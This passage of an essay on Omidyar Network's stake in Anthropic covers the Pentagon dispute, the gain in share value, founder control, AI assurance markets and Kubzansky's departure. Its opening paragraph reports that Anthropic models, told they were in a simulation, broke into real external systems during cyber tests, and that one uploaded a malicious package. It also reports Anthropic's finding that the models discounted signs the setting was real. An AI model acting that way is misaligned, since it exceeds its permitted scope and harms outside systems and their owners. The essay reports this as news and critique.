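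Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

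Investors who care most about safety could reasonably sell over these incidents, but Anthropic published them and criticized its own models' behavior, so investors who care about transparency could as reasonably stay. The funders had praised the company for both safety and transparency without ranking them. They would have had a much clearer reason to leave if Anthropic had concealed a break-in.

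### The dispute with the Pentagon

Kubzansky made his strongest public defense of the investment in March 2026. The Pentagon had demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful uses" of their technology. *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and surveillance of American citizens, and that defense officials replied that the law already prohibited those uses. When Anthropic refused to give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a "supply-chain risk", which could stop military suppliers from using Claude.

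Kubzansky told ImpactAlpha by email that when a company holds such a line under enormous government pressure, "that's our investment thesis in action." The line was narrower than his praise suggests. Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because it did not consider current models reliable enough for them. It had not refused military work, and commanders were using Claude to make intelligence assessments and identify targets. Axios and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the military used Claude against Iran hours after Hegseth's declaration.

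Other investors were divided over the dispute. Mathews (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* that J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's two limits but regretted the public quarrel. Russell said that America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints". Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the affair to help Anthropic, and thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had done the right thing even if it did not help.

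Russell's point about adversaries is serious, and the Pentagon did sign with OpenAI immediately, though Altman said that contract also ruled out both uses. But Russell's argument doesn't answer Anthropic's stated objection, because an unreliable weapon is still unreliable if China is building one.

The largest shareholders kept quiet. Albergotti reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the matter came up in a meeting with Hegseth. The shareholders' silence is hard to interpret, because one investor feared making things worse and another said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. Kubzansky spoke more freely, which is easier for a foundation that sells nothing to the Pentagon than for Amazon. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

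The episode supports Kubzansky's choice of company better than it supports his theory of influence. He had picked a company whose leaders would accept a loss to keep at least this commitment. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amodei needed the three funders to persuade him.

### The thirtyfold gain

In spring 2026, ImpactAlpha reported that the stake's value had risen about thirtyfold. The prices below are for one share as the funders bought it in 2024.

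| Date | Value of one share | Multiple of the 2024 price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2024 | about $30 | 1 |
| End of 2024 | about $56 | 1.9 |
| February 2026 | about $230 (estimate) | 8 |
| May 2026 | $589 | 20 |
| November 2026, at listing | about $830 (estimate) | 28 |

The 2024 figure comes from the Nathan Cummings Foundation's tax return, *Form 990-PF*, which valued the foundation's $1 million holding at $1,869,251. The February 2026 estimate scales the May price down to Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in its last funding round before the Pentagon dispute. The true price was probably a little higher, because there were fewer shares then.

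Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November at $83, compared with the earlier price of $589. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's value had risen to $1.5 trillion. These figures are consistent only if Anthropic had split each old share into about ten new ones. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). At that price, the gain was almost exactly thirtyfold.

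ImpactAlpha's figure was premature but about right by November. The last funding round before its article supports a gain of about eight times, and the rest of the figure may have reflected private trading or hopes for the listing. If the funders had kept all their shares, their $7.5 million investment was worth more than $200 million by November, including more than $40 million for Omidyar Network. Ramsey said the investment was never primarily about returns.

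### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public created five classes of common stock and offered the public only one, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The ordinary voting shares have the other 49.9%, so the founders win any vote decided by simple majority, even if every other shareholder opposes them.

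That vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects the other four. Zinner writes that the trustees choose their own successors and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot choose a director against the founders' wishes or remove a trustee.

This is partly what Kubzansky wanted. He had criticized shareholder primacy for years, and in 2024 the network praised the trust as "a buffer against direct investor influence." But the trust also limits the influence of well-intentioned investors, including the network. Kubzansky had also wanted power to move from shareholders to workers and the public, while Anthropic's structure moves it to seven founders and a handful of trustees. Employees and the public have no board seats of their own.

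*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says that founder control may protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but leaves decisions about safety and acceptable use to very few people. The Pentagon dispute is a fair argument for such protection, since a board that answered to Amazon might have settled. But the protection is only as good as the founders' judgment, and outsiders have little recourse if that judgment gets worse.

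Ownership is also concentrated. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google held 13.4%. Their shares carry no general vote, but more than a quarter of the profits on Anthropic's stock belong to these two companies, whose power Kubzansky criticized in 2023. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, or seven times the Ford Foundation's assets in 2024. Their power may therefore extend to philanthropy.

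Jurgens argued that an opponent of concentrated power could own part of Anthropic. The underlying technology has to be safe before anyone can use AI for good purposes, he said, so investors should help make it safe. In 2026 Kubzansky told impact investors to put money into every layer of AI and to take part in policy debates, and he planned to do the same through a new investor network. He saw owning shares as an addition to public rules, and Omidyar Network had continued to fund campaigns to regulate the industry.

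That answer is good enough for the purchase itself, since Anthropic would be just as powerful without Omidyar Network's 0.015% holding. But the answer does not address the conflict of interest, which grew with the share price. The network's shares are now worth more than the $30 million it first set aside for generative AI. New rules could lower their value by burdening Anthropic, or raise it by burdening only its rivals. The network announced its purchase, but legislators who hear from its grantees about AI regulation should know about the shares as well as the grants.

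## Appeals to employers and investors, 2025 to 2026

Late in his time at Omidyar Network, Kubzansky appealed to the companies that use AI and the investors who fund it. *Mike Kubzansky*, his profile on Fast Company Executive Board, a site linked to the business magazine, lists two articles he published as chief executive. In *Want your business to lead on AI? Work with your employees, not around them*, he urged employers to involve their staff in decisions about AI. In *AI is moving fast. Long-term investors can't afford to hesitate*, he asked investors to respond to AI as they had to climate change.

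Both articles came through the Fast Company Executive Board, which sells memberships to senior executives. Its *Qualify for Membership* lists editorial help and bylined articles on the magazine's website among the benefits, so their publication there doesn't show that the magazine's own editors would have chosen them. Kubzansky's fullest statement on worker power, in 2019, was also paid content.

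### Consultation and bargaining

The article for employers appeals to their self-interest, and its management advice is often right. Nurses and insurance clerks know which steps in a task go wrong and which exceptions the written procedure leaves out. A manager who installs software without asking them will probably discover these problems later, when they cost more to fix.

The advice works much less well when the employer intends to cut jobs. Suppose a call center asks its agents to help design a system that will answer most calls. The more they explain, the sooner the company can do without them, so they have good reason to keep quiet. The company also has little reason to listen to their objections, since it won't need their cooperation for long.

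Kubzansky's earlier case for worker power started from conflicts like this one and from what each side can refuse. An employer who consults the staff still makes the decision, so consultation gives workers power in that sense only if the employer loses something by ignoring their answer.

Unions and laws can limit how employers introduce technology. In 2023 the Culinary Union in Las Vegas threatened to strike and won contracts that give hotel workers advance notice of new technology, and $2,000 for each year of service if it eliminates their jobs. German employers need the agreement of a staff-elected works council before they introduce technology that can monitor employees. New York now requires fashion workers' consent for digital replicas of their likenesses. The Model Alliance, a partner of Omidyar Network, championed that law, according to the AP report in Action News Jax. Office workers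 usually can't refuse new software, even when a manager asks for their opinion.

More unions are now bargaining over AI. Partnership on AI's *AI is Reshaping our Jobs* mentions an agreement negotiated by the German actors' union BFFS and a report in which the AFL-CIO, a federation of 63 American unions, insists that AI should "make work better and safer." But more than nine in ten private-sector employees in the United States have no union. They are better off if their employer consults them, and Kubzansky's advice could help them sooner than a change in labor law would.

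### Cars and safe technology

In 2025 Kubzansky spoke to the Intentional Endowments Network, which encourages universities and other institutions to invest their endowments responsibly. The podcast Future of Finance released the talk. He warned that AI could displace workers, widen inequality, create monopolies and threaten democracy. He compared AI with earlier inventions such as the car to argue that good regulation makes lasting progress possible. He called on investors to lead in shaping AI, because "safe tech is better tech," and set out five actions for them to take.

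The history of the car supports him on regulation. Congress passed a national safety law in 1966, and new American cars had to have seat belts from 1968. Americans kept buying cars, and deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three quarters, partly because of better roads and medicine.

The history of seat belts gives less support to the idea that people will choose safety without being required to. In the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore a seat belt, even though cars already had them and they made driving safer. Use passed 90% only after nearly every state had made wearing one compulsory and police could fine drivers who didn't.

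Kubzansky was more skeptical of business at a panel held on October 22, 2025, by NationSwell, a network of social-impact leaders. "We shouldn't expect profit-driven companies to prioritize the public good," he said, because capitalism doesn't work that way. He said society would have to build the incentives and the accountability. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, told the audience, "You cannot regulate your way out of this," and put more weight on what organizations do themselves.

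His remark at the panel fits his older views better than the article for employers does. If safe technology were reliably better business, companies would build it without pressure. His two claims are compatible only where laws, courts or customers make unsafe technology expensive. The same condition applies to his appeal to investors, who also want a profit.

### Project Alexandria

In early April 2026, as he was handing over to Jawando, Kubzansky spoke at a forum of the Global Impact Investing Network, an industry body. ImpactAlpha reported that he told the investors there is "a professional industry that wants you to think it's too complicated", and called that idea "bullshit". He wanted them to invest throughout the AI stack, in data centers, models, the "orchestration" software that coordinates AI agents, and applications for health care, education and science.

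He also warned of "massive disruption coming into the rest of your portfolios." This is probably his best argument to investors. A pension fund invested in thousands of companies can't avoid AI by declining to buy AI stocks, because the banks, retailers and insurers it owns shares in are all adopting it.

Kubzansky said his next job would be to build an investor network with an affiliated fund. ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm* had reported in February that the plan, code-named Project Alexandria, was a spinoff from Omidyar Network and that he was already recruiting limited partners. The fund would back companies in AI infrastructure and in AI assurance, which covers testing and monitoring AI systems with products such as algorithm audits and deepfake detection. The network would help investors deal with AI developers and policymakers, and a policy arm would represent investors in Washington.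 Jurgens described its position as "pro-AI and pro-innovation" but in favor of sensible guardrails.

Omidyar Network said in March that Kubzansky would announce his new venture "in the coming months." As of early December, he does not appear to have disclosed its permanent name, its backers or a first investment.

A new fund is unlikely to influence AI infrastructure with its money. ImpactAlpha cites a JPMorgan estimate that investors will put $5 trillion into AI infrastructure over five years. Mozilla Ventures, which backs start-ups working on trustworthy AI, began with $35 million, and a fund of that size would supply less than 0.001% of the total.

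A small fund is much better spent on assurance, because $1 million can support a start-up for a year and few funds specialize in the field. Mozilla Ventures has made about 55 investments, and Juniper Ventures has made more than a dozen. The venture firm ex/ante, whose backers include the Ford Foundation, invests in privacy and in ways to check whether information is authentic.

### Who pays for AI assurance?

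Jurgens told ImpactAlpha that an assurance industry should supply "the seat belts and catalytic converters and stoplights" for AI. Car buyers pay for seat belts, which protect them. They also pay for catalytic converters, but few would choose one if the law didn't require it, because it mostly cleans the air for others. Cities pay for stoplights out of taxes.

Some AI assurance protects the buyer, as a seat belt does, and companies will buy it even if no law requires them to. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. A bank that knows of the case will pay for a way to detect such calls. A hospital may well pay to test a diagnostic tool, because patients could sue over the tool's mistakes.

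An audit of hiring software, like a catalytic converter, mainly benefits people other than the buyer. Applicants whom the software wrongly rejects seldom find out why and cannot order an audit. An employer may order one to protect itself, but it then chooses the auditor and may look for a lenient one. Banks did something similar before 2008, when they paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

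A legal duty helps only if companies can't easily avoid it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission bias audits and publish the results. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers could largely decide for themselves whether the law covered their software, so the low number doesn't show how many broke it.

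Three states now regulate the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employee whistleblowers. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

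Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Only the Illinois law guarantees auditors any customers, probably fewer than a dozen. Those companies will need specialists who can judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The law creates no demand for deepfake detection or audits of hiring software. Sales of those products will still depend on customers' fears or on laws that states have yet to pass.

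Project Alexandria would therefore have a financial interest in its own lobbying, because a fund that owns audit companies gains when legislators make audits compulsory. This interest is no reason to oppose such laws, since the people who understand a safety product best are often those who sell it. But legislators should ask whether an audit they require would find real faults or only give auditors work.

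### The climate comparison

In his article for investors, Kubzansky credited them with helping to reduce climate risk by creating standards, shaping what companies disclose and investing in infrastructure for the future. He thought they could do the same for AI.

They achieved most on disclosure. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, set up a task force on what companies should tell investors about climate risk. Thousands of companies came to support its recommendations, and several governments made such reports compulsory. Dan Firger, a climate finance adviser, wrote that the regulators' sponsorship gave the project legitimacy. His guest article for ImpactAlpha, *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, was based on a white paper that his firm published with Omidyar Network.

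Kubzansky's organization funded the same idea for AI as one of three funders of the AI Disclosures Project, which aims to develop "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" modeled on accounting rules (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*). Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* recommends that companies report on AI under existing disclosure standards. This part of the climate comparison is sound, because investors can't value a company properly if they don't know how much it depends on AI or what could go wrong.

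But a company can report its emissions accurately without cutting them. Some evidence suggests that investors influenced emissions as well as reporting. José Azar and three other economists found in *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (2021) that companies tended to cut emissions more when BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more of their shares. This is only a correlation, and the companies may have had other reasons to cut emissions.

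The best-known victory came at ExxonMobil in 2021, when Engine No. 1, a small investment firm, won three board seats after campaigning on climate and the company's poor returns. Two years later Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer, a large shale oil producer, for about $60 billion. In 2024 Exxon sued two investors who had proposed faster emissions cuts.

Other companies also retreated. BP cut its planned spending on renewable energy in 2025, and the main alliance of banks committed to net-zero emissions shut down the same year. Firger blamed the political backlash partly on the investors, saying they had let their frameworks drift into wider social questions and confused the market with so many overlapping initiatives.

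Investors put large sums into wind and solar power, but mostly where governments had made it profitable through subsidies or guaranteed prices. Overall, investor pressure changed what companies published much more than what they produced.

Some AI developers will be harder for investors to pressure than Exxon was. Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of Exxon, only slightly more than the three funders' 0.015% of Anthropic, and won because much larger shareholders voted with it. Outside investors can't form such a majority at Anthropic, where the founders and a trust choose the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin do at Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon give each share one vote, so a campaign there would have a better chance.

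Firger also pointed out that AI has no equivalent of greenhouse gas emissions, a single measure that everyone accepts. Investors can compare two oil companies by how many tons they emit, but they have no similar way to measure whether one company's use of AI does more harm than another's.

The AI campaigners can give fund managers a more immediate reason to act than climate campaigners can, because AI could disrupt the managers' holdings within a few years. Much of the damage from climate change will come after today's managers have retired. *What Can Investors Do About Climate Change* (2026), a report that draws on workshops with more than 60 asset owners and managers, treats climate change as a material financial risk but calls its link to financial markets highly uncertain.

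Kubzansky's network would also be one of many groups working on AI. Since 2022 the coalition behind World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) has pressed technology companies on ethical AI, and ImpactAlpha reported that it includes more than 60 investors managing over $11 trillion. Thomas Abrams of the Principles for Responsible Investment, a large international investor group, says its work on AI includes directing members to existing guidance. Another network risks the duplication that Firger criticized in climate finance, unless its lobbying in Washington offers something the others lack.

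The larger difficulty is that investors are unlikely to object to harms that raise profits. Firger advised campaigners to base their case on financial materiality, meaning effects big enough to change what a company is worth. This covers lawsuits, security failures and products that don't work, but not a successful plan to replace half the staff, which raises profits and usually pleases shareholders. Kubzansky's early criticism of shareholder primacy was largely about profitable harms of this kind.

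*When Workers' Capital Funds Their Own Displacement*, an opinion piece in Institutional Investor, argues that union pension funds hold their money in trust for workers and should invest accordingly. Its example is the Service Employees International Union, whose members have more than $1 trillion in combined pension assets. But federal law requires the trustees of private pension plans to put members' retirement income first, so they can't give up much of it to save members' jobs. They can more easily ask companies to disclose their automation plans and consult their staff.

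### Kubzansky's departure

Omidyar Network announced on March 11, 2026 that Jawando would succeed Kubzansky, in what it called a planned transition. She had worked in Congress, at Google and at the Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, before joining the network in 2021. She became its president in 2025. Between its founding and the announcement, the network had committed more than $1.9 billion.

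Kubzansky had conceded that technology companies will always outspend philanthropy, and he acknowledged to AP that foundations are not known for coordinating well. These limits help explain why he next appealed to pension and insurance funds. The funds manage trillions of dollars, far more than any foundation, and AI companies have more reason to listen to them.

Jawando kept the network's commitment to public rules. She told AP that responsible AI should not be "just one company's mantra" and that the problem is the lack of a public governance framework. The network will keep supporting advocates of technology regulation and trying to influence state legislatures, despite President Trump's executive order seeking to curtail state AI rules. She shares Kubzansky's dislike of shareholder primacy, and said that having to think about shareholders every three months narrows an organization's ambition.

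She wants to consult more with communities that have had little say over AI. The network supports Fallon Wilson, co-founder of the #BlackTechFutures Research Institute, who teaches AI literacy with historically Black colleges and African American churches. It also hopes to identify models for responsible data centers that take account of carbon emissions and neighbors' views. AP reported that the network funds AI researchers who want to advance health care, although its 2024 strategy had ruled out funding applications in that field. Investors hardly featured in the plans she described to AP.
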